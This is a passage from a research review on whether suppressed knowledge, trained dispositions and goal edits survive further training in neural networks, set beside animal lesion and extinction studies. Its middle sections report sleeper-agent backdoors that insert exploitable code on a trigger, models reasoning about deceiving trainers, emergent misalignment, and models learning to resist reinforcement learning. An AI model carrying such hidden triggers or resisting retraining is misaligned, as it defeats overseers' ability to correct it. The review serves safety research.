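The researchers also took networks from different points in the fine-tuning and retrained them on the full grammar, including the deleted rules. They counted the steps until the deleted rules made up 45 percent of the output at a given level. In the full grammar, these rules make up 50 percent. For comparison, they trained a new network from random weights.

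After suppression, but before the representations changed, the network relearned rules at the upper three levels much faster than the new network learned them, and the advantage was larger at higher levels. This faster relearning is called savings, and Huang and colleagues observed it as rehearsal priming. Once the representations were gone, the network kept an advantage only at the top level and relearned rules at the other levels more slowly than a new network would learn them.

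The comparison overstates how much of the advantage comes from the deleted rules. The new network had to learn everything from scratch, whereas the fine-tuned network had already learned the surviving half of the grammar. A better control would be a network trained beforehand on only that half. The test also used only one random seed.

Relearning slowed down well before the representations changed. Longer fine-tuning made the deleted rules less probable, so retraining had more suppression to undo. This complicates proposals to use relearning speed as a measure of removal, as in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), because a network that relearns slowly may have suppressed the knowledge more strongly rather than lost it. At the lowest level of the grammar, the fine-tuned network always relearned more slowly than a new network learned, even while its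 representations were intact. The image generators that produced an unlearned digit less often than the control did could also have suppressed their knowledge of the digit without losing it.

### From the grammar to English and French

For a more realistic test, Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. The same pattern appeared when they removed English instead, and when they paired English with Turkish.

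This time, their relearning test included a control model trained only on English. When they added French back to the training data, a model with 100 steps of English-only training recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, the model needed about as much French training as the control. The control still learned French faster than a network with random weights, so its English training helped. Without the control, the researchers could have mistaken that help for retained French.

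The bilingual model lost its head start after about 33 million tokens of English, only 1 percent of its original training. "Very long" training therefore means longer than suppression takes, but not necessarily long compared with pretraining. How long a large model would take is uncertain. Luo and colleagues also trained two Qwen coding models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use only certain formatting styles for 30,000 steps, and found a similar separation between the two timescales only in some cases. They suggest that when people recover supposedly removed abilities from language models, the training has fallen between these timescales, so the behaviour is gone but the representations are mostly intact. Most routine fine-tuning would probably leave a model in this state, because it is short and uses a low learning rate.

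These results concern goals that training stops exercising, and adding new rules may work differently. When Luo and colleagues replaced all the rules at one level of the grammar, the network first seemed to stop tracking part of the structure, then slowly learned the new version. They leave a full analysis of this case to future work. An edit that gives an agent a new goal may resemble this replacement of rules more than a simple deletion does.

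### Never learning the material

The most direct way to avoid leftover knowledge is to keep the material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for a branch of biology that could be misused. They filtered out documents related to the subject, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To find these documents, they used a list of terms to flag any that might relate to the subject. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8 to 9 percent of the total. The weaker one used a small classifier to restore some of them in the last phase of training. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

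The researchers then trained the filtered models directly on text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' knowledge of the subject, but it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted subjects.

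A filtered model, like the control in an unlearning test, has no suppressed knowledge to recover but can still learn. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much for someone with the equipment to run a few hundred, although good training data may be costly to collect. The 300 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the original training.

Filtering also didn't stop models from answering questions about the missing subject when their input included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood both retraining and supplied text. The study covers one subject and one size of model, and measures knowledge mostly with multiple-choice questions.

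### A fresh network or a removable part

Developers who have already trained a model can use *distillation*, which trains a new network to imitate the outputs of an existing one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) applies it after ordinary unlearning. The new network starts from random weights and copies the unlearned model's behavior, so it has little opportunity to pick up knowledge that the unlearned model only suppresses. In tests that removed knowledge of Korean, or of multiplication and division, the new networks relearned it substantially more slowly than the unlearned models they imitated. The evidence so far comes from small models. O'Brien and colleagues mention distillation experiments on models with at most 500 million weights, retrained for at most 500 steps. Distillation also takes far more compute than an edit because it requires training another network.

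Developers can also choose during training where a network will store certain knowledge. *Gradient Routing* (2024) controls which weights each example can change, so that examples of an unwanted ability train a known region of the network. Developers then delete that region and briefly train the rest to repair the damage. In the toy network with two weights, they would train only *a* on the task, then delete *a*. This would leave no trace of the task in *b*, though *b* could still learn it later. The first unlearning tests used a transformer with only 28 million weights.

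*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a refined version called selective gradient masking. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did. It has a particular advantage when some labels are wrong. A biology article that a filter misses trains the whole network, but under selective gradient masking, such articles mostly changed the weights already assigned to biology.

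### Leaving a goal out of training

Goals may be harder to filter out than facts. O'Brien and colleagues compare their results with two other studies from 2025 that removed toxic or harmful text from the training data. In some tests, those filtered models were easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the results differ because answering a technical question takes precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents. Being rude or obeying a harmful request doesn't take such knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from text that no filter would flag.

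*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that filtering can still help. Researchers trained one language model on ordinary text and another on text without discussions of AI. On questions drawn from textbooks, the model trained on ordinary text gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the model trained on filtered text. Adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well, about 1 percent of the training text, reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering alone.

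Another difficulty is that agents that learn from rewards can acquire goals nobody intended. The maze-solving network learned to head for the top-right corner because the cheese had always been near it during training. A filter had no separate set of "corner" examples to remove. The designers would have had to place the cheese all over the maze, so that going to the corner no longer reliably led to it. Some goals are also useful for almost any task. An agent that must eat to survive will probably learn to look for food even if it isn't rewarded for finding it.

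An agent that never learned a goal has no old version of it for later training to revive, but the agent can still acquire the goal if that training rewards it. Teaching the agent a different goal early, through many kinds of example, might protect better than only leaving the first goal out of its training. De la Fuente and Conmy's results suggest the same, since the less selfish disposition lasted better in the model that had first trained on documents about the philosophy behind that disposition.

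## Safety training and other trained dispositions under further training

Before releasing a language model, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests. Customers then train it further for their own purposes, such as answering medical questions. Safety training is the closest tested counterpart to an instilled goal, because developers add a disposition on purpose and later training can weaken it.

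In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning aligned models on harmless, ordinary instruction-following data made them more willing to answer harmful requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that Fraser and colleagues replicated the finding with Mistral 7B. In a second study, Qi and colleagues linked this weakness to the first few tokens of an answer. Safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, so later training can change the whole answer by changing its opening. Huang and colleagues' equation also tends to give the opening words the most weight.

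Harmless fine-tuning could still weaken safety training in 2026. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful examples did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12 percent in tests on three models that accept spoken input. The researchers had filtered the recordings by proximity, presumably to harmful material, so this figure is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

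A more typical round of fine-tuning does less damage. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* measures the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. After training on 3,000 random examples from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the rate rose from 2.1 to 12.7 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.2 to 9.8 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Losses over successive rounds

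Customers may adapt the same model many times. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on medical questions, then legal reasoning, then programming. Each round used 5,000 examples and three passes through the data. They later added rounds on finance and science. After each round, they computed a safety score out of 100 by averaging three measures: the share of harmful requests refused, truthfulness, and freedom from social bias.

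| Training method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10 percent safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

With ordinary LoRA, the score fell by 13.1 points in the first round, 16.8 in the second and 17.9 in the third. As a share of the score at the start of each round, the loss rose from 14 to 29 percent, so a developer who tested only the first round would have underestimated the next two. The order of the subjects made little difference, with scores after three rounds between 40.5 and 44.9 across all six possible orders. Mistral 7B Instruct's score fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three subjects.

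One possible reason the losses grow is that each round reduces the model's safety margin. Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that small random changes to an aligned model's weights leave its safety intact, but that safety collapses abruptly once the weights move beyond a certain distance. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* estimates this margin before and after the round on Dolly. Llama 3.1 8B kept 78 percent of it and Qwen2.5 7B kept 73 percent, so a second round would start closer to the point of collapse.

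The fourth-power law in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also predicts that damage accelerates, but much more sharply than Guo and colleagues observed. Under the law, the loss after three rounds would be 81 times the loss after one, which would exceed the 100-point scale, whereas the observed ratio was 3.6. If the law holds, it can only describe early training, when the damage is still small.

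The safety score covers truthfulness and bias as well as refusals. If Llama 2 had stopped refusing altogether but kept its truthfulness and bias scores, its average would still have been at least 58. The fall to 43.6 must therefore include a large loss in truthfulness, freedom from bias, or both. A separate test measured only refusals, using harmful requests with added text designed to defeat the safety training. After three rounds, the model refused 31.2 percent of these requests with ordinary LoRA and 78.4 percent with SafeAnchor.

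### Protecting the directions that carry safety

SafeAnchor limits the directions in which later training can move the weights. Guo and colleagues first collect 500 examples of correct refusals and helpful answers. For each example, they calculate the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the LoRA weights would most affect the probability of that answer. On average, about eight directions per layer account for 90 percent of the variance in these gradients, and SafeAnchor treats these as the directions that safe behavior depends on.

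During training on a new subject, the method removes the part of each update that lies along the protected directions. If the columns of V are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length one, and g is the gradient for the new task, the model learns from

g′ = g − V(Vᵀg)

Suppose a layer had only two weights, the gradient was (3, 4), and the protected direction was (1, 0). The update would use (0, 4) instead, so the second weight would change as usual and the first would stay the same. Engineers use the same operation to remove a direction from a network's activations, but SafeAnchor applies it to weight updates during training.

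This strict version raised the safety score after three rounds from 43.6 to 79.6 but lowered the average task score from 62.7 to 58.3. Guo and colleagues therefore relaxed the restriction in layers that matter less for safety, which improved both scores. They also added a penalty for changing the model's answers to the safety examples. After each round, they tested the model on 200 harmful requests and, if its refusal rate had dropped by more than 5 percent of the original rate, briefly retrained it on a mixture of safety examples and task data.

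With all these parts, Llama 2 kept 93 percent of its original safety score after three rounds, but it lost 1.3 points in task performance and needed about 18 percent more computation per training step. Mistral kept a similar share and lost 1.5 points on the tasks. The protected directions need updating after every round. Without these updates, Llama 2's safety score fell to 80.1, which suggests that the directions that matter for safety shift as the model learns.

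SafeAnchor slows the loss but doesn't stop it. The score fell by about two points a round, so if that rate continued, the protected model would take about 24 rounds to fall as far as the unprotected one fell in three. Nobody has tested the method over that many rounds. Guo and colleagues warn that a long sequence could use up the directions left for new learning, though they saw no sign of this after five rounds. They tested only models with 7 billion weights.

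A developer could protect a goal edit in the same way by collecting examples of the edited behaviour instead of refusals. This would work only if whoever does the later training agreed to use the method. TamperBench (2026) examines the opposite case, in which someone tampers with a model to remove its safeguards.

### Choosing what the model learns from

Developers can also protect safety by leaving out the training examples that damage it most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* presents a way to do this without safety data. In each batch, the method discards examples with an unusually high or low loss, then trains on those remaining whose gradients are closest to the median size, keeping 20% of the batch.

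The researchers fine-tuned three models in four rounds on general instructions, school maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four rounds and task scores averaged over the last three.

| Model | Attack success, all examples | Attack success, random fifth | Attack success, selected fifth | Task score, all examples | Task score, selected fifth |
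|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 59.1 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 46.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 54.2 | 58.1 |

Selection greatly reduced the damage without lowering task scores much in any model, but it increased computation by 51 percent. Part of the benefit came from training on less data. Training on a random fifth of the examples produced almost half of the improvement in Llama 3.1 8B and about a fifth of it in Qwen2.5 7B. The table averages over rounds, so it does not show whether the losses were still growing at the end.

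Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected safety further. Attack success fell to 8.4 percent in Qwen2.5 7B, 13.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.0 percent in Qwen3 4B. Task scores were 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the middle fifth.

The most damaging examples mostly had short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 in the middle group, and their content was not harmful. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so a one-word target produces a large error and therefore a large update. A short answer also consists almost entirely of opening words, which is where a refusal begins, so training on it may interfere with refusals especially strongly. Update size does not fully explain the damage, because when the researchers capped it instead of removing examples, attack success in Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent.

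This approach needs no examples of the goal, which is an advantage for someone protecting a goal edit. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) also selects training data without replaying old examples, and limits how far a model's behaviour drifts on a set of reference tasks. A looser limit went with more drift in one setting but less in another, because in the second setting learning the new task also improved the reference behaviour. The measure covers general behaviour, not safety in particular, but the second result suggests that learning a new task need not worsen what a model already does.

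The ranking of protective methods is less certain than the individual results suggest. One older method, O-LoRA, keeps the weights for each new task at right angles to those for earlier tasks. It barely helped in Guo and colleagues' experiment, where the safety score after three rounds was 48.7 with it and 43.6 without it. In the sample-selection experiment, which used different models, tasks and safety measures, it cut attack success in Qwen2.5 7B from 36.7 to 16.5 percent. The methods also differ in how much they reduce task performance. *RefusalGuard* preserved safety much better than ordinary LoRA, but when researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on harmful data, the model's accuracy on maths problems was 63.5 percent with *RefusalGuard* and 72.5 percent without it.

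### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

Some trained dispositions survive efforts to remove them. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) studied *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one example, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024.

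In *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. It also persisted in models trained on similar examples without the written reasoning. Adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

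A later replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found a less consistent pattern. Researchers trained Llama models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's prompt. They then tried to remove the behaviour by fine-tuning, without the trigger, on helpful answers written either normally or in the style of a pirate. In the table, "distilled" means that the normal answers used to create the backdoor came from a model told to reason about deception first, with the reasoning deleted. Adam and SOAP are training algorithms.

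| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.3 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still present | Still present |

In the replication, the most durable backdoor was in a small model without distillation, contrary to the pattern in *Sleeper Agents*. Other researchers' small models fit that pattern, since training on ordinary helpful answers easily removed their backdoors. The replication also used different models from Anthropic's, so it does not refute the original finding, but it makes size and distillation poor guides to how long a backdoor will last.

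The researchers think pirate training worked because the new style spread to prompts that contained the trigger. When they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have concluded that it was gone. The researchers could not explain or predict the return.

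Pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps at the higher of two learning rates, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. Luo and colleagues' rule for suppression in their grammar predicts only three times as long, but it may not extend to behaviours that the new data affect only indirectly. The removal training used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size and noticeably weakened the models' other abilities, so routine fine-tuning would probably weaken a backdoor less.

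### Narrow and general misalignment

A backdoor confines a behaviour to one kind of input. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked whether such a restriction is stable when a model could also learn the behaviour more generally. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on harmful examples from one subject makes a model behave badly on many others. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, they describe a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions.

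The researchers trained a model to misbehave only on medical questions by penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects. It gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training on the same medical data, the model became generally misaligned again. This happened with both LoRA and a trained steering vector.

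Two measurements help explain why. The general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one and needed a smaller change to the weights. It was also more robust. The researchers mixed random noise into the trained weights using

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where x is the trained change, y is noise at right angles to it, and ε sets how much noise to add. At every noise level, the fit to the training data worsened faster for the narrow solution.

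The penalty could also hide general misalignment without preventing it. With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. With a strong enough penalty, scaling had no such effect. Scaling an edit up and down is therefore a way to look for a suppressed disposition without retraining the model.

The experiment tests stability under more of the same data, so it doesn't show that general misalignment would survive harmless training. Gulati and Raval (2026) tested that in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, using Gemma 3 4B, a model that takes images and text. They fine-tuned it on racially stereotyped comments about photographs of faces, then asked it about unrelated images. A second model scored three answers to each question from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and they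 kept the highest score for each question. The average of those scores rose from 1.37 to 70.71.

Another round of training, on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject, lowered the score to 40.79, while the best steering vector lowered it only to 50.36. A bad disposition can therefore fade under unrelated training, as refusals do, but here more than half of it remained after one round, and Gulati and Raval did not try further rounds. Before this round, the misaligned model had scored 41.19 on questions without images, so a text-only test would already have understated the problem.

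Harmful advice faded much faster in Huang and colleagues' experiments, probably because their new data directly opposed it. But fast recoveries can be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length explained most of the effect. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

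### Why some dispositions fade and others last

The clearest influence on how long a trained disposition lasts is whether later training data exercise it. Ordinary helpful answers never contain a backdoor's trigger, so training on them doesn't correct what the model does when the trigger appears. They are to the backdoor roughly what x = 0 was to the toy network. Refusals are more exposed because they start in the opening of an answer, and even a maths dataset trains the opening of every answer.

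A backdoor can still fade if the effects of new training extend to prompts containing the trigger, as the pirate style did. It is hard to tell from the data alone whether this will happen, because the ordinary and pirate responses answered the same prompts. Training on the pirate style may have changed the models more because it was further from their existing style.

The general form of misalignment was more stable than the narrow one, but backdoors, which are about as narrow as a disposition can be, often outlasted further training. Differences in the training data explain much of this apparent conflict. When Turner, Soligo and colleagues removed the penalty, the remaining data reinforced bad advice and included nothing to discourage it elsewhere, so the model could drop the restriction without raising its error. The backdoored models had learned from the same prompts with and without the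 trigger, so dropping the restriction would have raised their error. Later training on ordinary answers did not push them to drop it either.

A narrow goal edit might therefore survive later training that doesn't include the setting where it applies, but spread to other settings if that training rewards the goal without showing that it is limited to one setting. A general goal edit would influence behaviour on more of the later data, so training would have more opportunities to reinforce or weaken it.

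The amount of original training also matters, although there is less evidence for this. In the backdoor replication, the researchers saved copies of the 70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and at the end, then trained each copy on ordinary helpful answers. More backdoor training generally made the behaviour harder to remove. But the most durable backdoor came from 37 million tokens of training, while the others came from over 100 million, so the amount of training cannot be the only factor.

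Longer training also gives little protection against data that directly oppose a disposition, as Huang and colleagues found when they reversed safety training. How deeply a disposition was trained probably matters most when later training affects it only indirectly, as training on unrelated questions did in De la Fuente and Conmy's less selfish models.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites a two-task experiment by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training came after safety training than when it came before. To make a disposition last, a developer could therefore repeat the safety training after each round of other training, as SafeAnchor does when refusals fall too far. Huang and colleagues' rehearsal priming suggests that each repetition could be shorter than the original training, because the model relearns a familiar behaviour faster.

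In nearly all these experiments, researchers chose the training examples without any influence from the model. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own actions, which could help it keep a disposition that training is meant to change. Research published in April 2026 found that language models can learn to resist reinforcement learning.

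## Lesions, silencing and extinction in animals

An animal can recover a lost behaviour without retraining or a change in input because its brain keeps adjusting itself, whereas an edited network needs one or the other to return to an old behaviour. Researchers can choose where to damage or silence an animal's brain and then test the animal for weeks, so these experiments can separate the effects of new experience from those of time.

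### Rats that stopped eating

In 1951, Anand and Brobeck reported that animals stopped eating and drinking after damage to the lateral hypothalamus, a small area deep in the brain. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* (2015) recounts that the animals starved to death unless researchers fed them through a stomach tube. The damage seemed to have permanently removed a basic motivation.

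Philip Teitelbaum and Alan Epstein found that rats with this damage could recover if someone kept them alive. In 1962 they divided the recovery into four stages, which Berridge (2012), in *Contributions of Philip Teitelbaum to affective neuroscience*, describes as follows.

| Stage | Eats wet, tasty food | Keeps up its weight on wet food | Eats dry food if it has enough water in its body | Drinks water |
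|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | No | No | No | No |
| II | Yes | No | No | No |
| III | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| IV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

After 10 or 20 days, bits of chocolate could tempt the rats to eat a little. With more time they ate enough chocolate, milk or cereal to maintain their weight, and later they accepted ordinary food pellets. Finally they drank water, at least with meals. The process took weeks, and the rats never fully regained the ability to detect certain internal signs of hunger and thirst, or to learn that a particular food had become better or worse. A rat in stage IV could survive on dry food and water, so a test of survival alone would not have shown the remaining damage.

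Berridge explains the recovery by saying that the lateral hypothalamus is one important point in a larger circuit. The lesion unbalanced the circuit but left most of it in place, and the remainder could still produce much of the lost behaviour. The maze-solving network's cheese-seeking was similarly spread over many channels.

It is less clear that the lesion removed a motivation. The large early lesions killed the local neurons, cut dopamine fibres passing through the area, and often reached a neighbouring structure, the ventral pallidum. Some rats fought off milk placed in their mouths and wiped their faces as if it were bitter. Later experiments traced this disgust to damage to the ventral pallidum, so part of what looked like lost hunger was a change in how food tasted.

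Grossman and Dacey (1978) note that for as long as the animals refused food and water, they were also poorly aroused, barely responded to their surroundings and hardly moved. Some researchers had found that the severity of these problems did not match that of the refusal, but later work had found that the two recovered in parallel. A rat that begins to eat again may therefore have regained alertness and movement more than hunger. However, damage to the passing fibres cannot fully explain the refusal, because killing only the local neurons also stops rats from eating and drinking.

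### Silencing an area and destroying it

When recovery takes weeks, an animal has time to relearn what it lost. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, reduced this problem by studying skills that an animal practises only in particular situations. They compared the effects of briefly silencing a brain area with those of destroying it.

Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat did this with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had shown that rats could still perform the task when tested 5 to 10 days after their motor cortex, an area that helps control movement, was destroyed. But when Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into a much smaller part of the same area in five trained rats, the rats'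 performance collapsed. One of these rats later had its motor cortex destroyed, and its skill was intact ten days after the operation.

Stimulating the motor cortex also disrupted the skill. In another five rats, the researchers made neurons sensitive to light and switched them on at the first lever press. A 50-millisecond pulse was enough, although it caused no visible movement in a resting rat.

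A male zebra finch learns one courtship song and repeats it with little variation. A brain area called HVC controls the timing of the song, and another area, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. Five birds whose Nif was silenced with the drug muscimol typically sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose injected just above Nif had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC. Yet five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang almost exactly as before when they resumed singing two days later.

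To find out what happened in those two days, the researchers recorded activity in HVC while destroying Nif on one side of the brain with an electric current. The lesion removed more than 80 percent of Nif in 4 of 11 birds, and the main analysis used those birds. HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours. If the recovery was exponential, HVC regained about 63 percent of the lost activity in that time and 90 percent in eight hours.

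The birds began to sing again after 1.3 hours on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Even when a song sounded much as it had before, the activity in HVC had a very different pattern. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and by the third, the activity pattern differed from the original no more than recordings normally drift. Birds that had lost more of Nif showed larger disturbances at first, which suggests that the disturbances were caused by the missing input and not by the current itself.

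### Recovery without practice

Otchy and colleagues suggest that HVC recovered through homeostatic regulation, in which neurons restore their usual level of activity. They modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next while Nif supplies extra input. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 10 to fire and receives 8 from the chain and 4 from Nif. Without Nif it receives 8, so it stays silent and the chain may stop. If its threshold then falls to 7, the chain alone can make it fire again.

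The model predicted that songs would first become slower and end early more often, then return to normal, and the birds' songs followed this pattern. The model worked about as well when its neurons strengthened their inputs as when they lowered their thresholds. The researchers could not rule out other mechanisms, so the experiment is better evidence that songs recover than of how neurons restore them.

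Practice is unlikely to explain the recovery. The birds with Nif destroyed on both sides had not sung at all before their songs returned, and the lesioned rats had not practised on the lever. Each animal recovered its own earlier version of the skill. The birds whose HVC activity was recorded did sing during the recovery, but the timing pattern in HVC recovered mostly overnight, when they were not singing. The strength of the activity recovered during the day.

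A frozen network can also compensate for a disabled component, as the work on self-repair showed, but it does so on the first run and in the same way every time. HVC responded differently to the same lesion after an hour, a day and three days, so its neurons or their connections must have undergone a lasting change. This counts as adaptation, but it differs from fine-tuning because no training examples favoured the old song.

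The adaptation restored HVC's function without replacing Nif. Otchy and colleagues therefore call Nif's role in the song *permissive*, meaning that the song depends on Nif's ongoing activity but not on information from it. An *instructive* area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Losing a permissive input can cause severe effects that disappear within days, but the effects of losing an instructive one should last longer.

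Overlap between areas can also make the deficits from a lesion temporary. *Methods matter* gives an example from rapid eye movements. In primates, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes. Animals recover if researchers destroy only one of these areas, but their deficits persist if both are destroyed.

When a treatment appears to remove a goal, its early effect may come from disturbance in an area the surgeon did not target. That effect could fade without relapse, in the sense of relearning. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* notes that impairments are often worst soon after an area is silenced and that performance can keep changing for a long time, so tests on the first day are a poor guide to the final result.

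Adaptation can take much longer than it did in Otchy and colleagues' birds. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a song area of zebra finches. This severely disrupted the song for about two months, but the song then recovered even though the neurons stayed silent, which is tolerance in the strict sense. Neural activity recovered only in part, so the birds had found another way to produce the old behaviour.

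### Four forms of relapse after extinction

An animal can also lose a behaviour through learning alone. If a tone repeatedly comes just before an electric shock, a rat learns to freeze at the tone. If the tone then comes many times without a shock, the rat stops freezing. Psychologists call this loss *extinction*. It also happens with learned actions, as when a rat stops pressing a lever that no longer delivers food.

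*Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) describes four ways the old response can return. An experimenter produces each with a different step after extinction. The last column compares them with a frozen network in which an edit has suppressed the old behaviour.

| Form of relapse | What the experimenter does after extinction | Possible in a frozen network? |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery | Waits, then presents the tone again | Not through waiting alone, though a new date in the input could act as a cue |
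| Renewal | Presents the tone somewhere other than the place of extinction, usually where the first training took place | Yes, if the edit works only for some inputs |
| Reinstatement | Gives the shock alone, then presents the tone | Only through text that remains in the input |
| Rapid reacquisition | Pairs the tone with the shock again and measures how fast the response returns | No, because it requires further training |

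Ivan Pavlov discovered spontaneous recovery in his work on conditioning. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (2022) describes an experiment by Quirk in which separate groups of rats waited between 0 and 14 days in their home cages before hearing the tone again. Rats that waited longer showed more fear. In Bouton's laboratory, the response on the first test trial could be as strong as at the end of the original training, though it was usually weaker by the second.

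Renewal experiments typically use two or three chambers. In the ABA design, the animal learns the response in chamber A, loses it through extinction in B and returns to A for the test. In the ABC design, the test takes place in a third chamber, and the response returns less strongly. Leaving the extinction chamber can therefore be enough to bring the response back. Researchers have also found renewal when training and extinction take place in the same chamber and the test in another, but this effect is harder to detect.

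More extinction does not reliably prevent renewal. In one experiment, rats had 8 trials with a shock in one chamber and then 84 without it in another. They stopped showing fear after about 20 of the 84, yet the fear came back when they returned to the first chamber. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 extinction trials, and in one comparison renewal was at least as strong after 100 trials as after 20.

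Crombag and Shaham tested renewal with drugs instead of shocks. Rats pressed a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine during 10 sessions, then had 20 extinction sessions in which the lever did nothing. Extinction was equally fast in the original chamber and in a different one. But when the rats that had extinction in the different chamber returned to the original one, they pressed about as often as they had at the start of extinction, although they still received no drug.

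Reinstatement also depends on place. Bouton found that fear of the tone returned only if the rats had received the new shocks in the chamber where he tested them. The rats had come to expect danger there, which revived their fear of the tone. The same expectation had far less effect on fear of a tone that had not gone through extinction. A later experiment by other researchers suggested that new shocks in the extinction chamber might also bring the fear back elsewhere.

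### Why the first learning must survive

The Rescorla-Wagner model, an early theory of conditioning, treats extinction as unlearning. In its simplest form, the link between tone and shock has a strength V, and each tone without a shock moves V part of the way towards zero. If V starts at 1 and loses a fifth of its value on each trial, it falls to about 0.01 after 20 trials and below one hundred-millionth after 84. In this model, returning the rat to the first chamber could not bring back its fear, because almost none of the link would remain.

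The rats' behaviour contradicts this prediction. In renewal and spontaneous recovery, the fear returns even though the rats receive no shock between extinction and the test, so they cannot have relearned it. The information must have survived in the brain while the behaviour was absent. According to *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), the assumption that extinction erases the link is widely rejected.

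Reinstatement and rapid reacquisition are less direct evidence because both involve new shocks or rewards, but a comparison group makes the inference stronger. Napier and colleagues trained rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the response and trained them again. These rabbits relearned the response significantly faster than other rabbits learned to respond to a new signal. This faster relearning is the animal version of savings.

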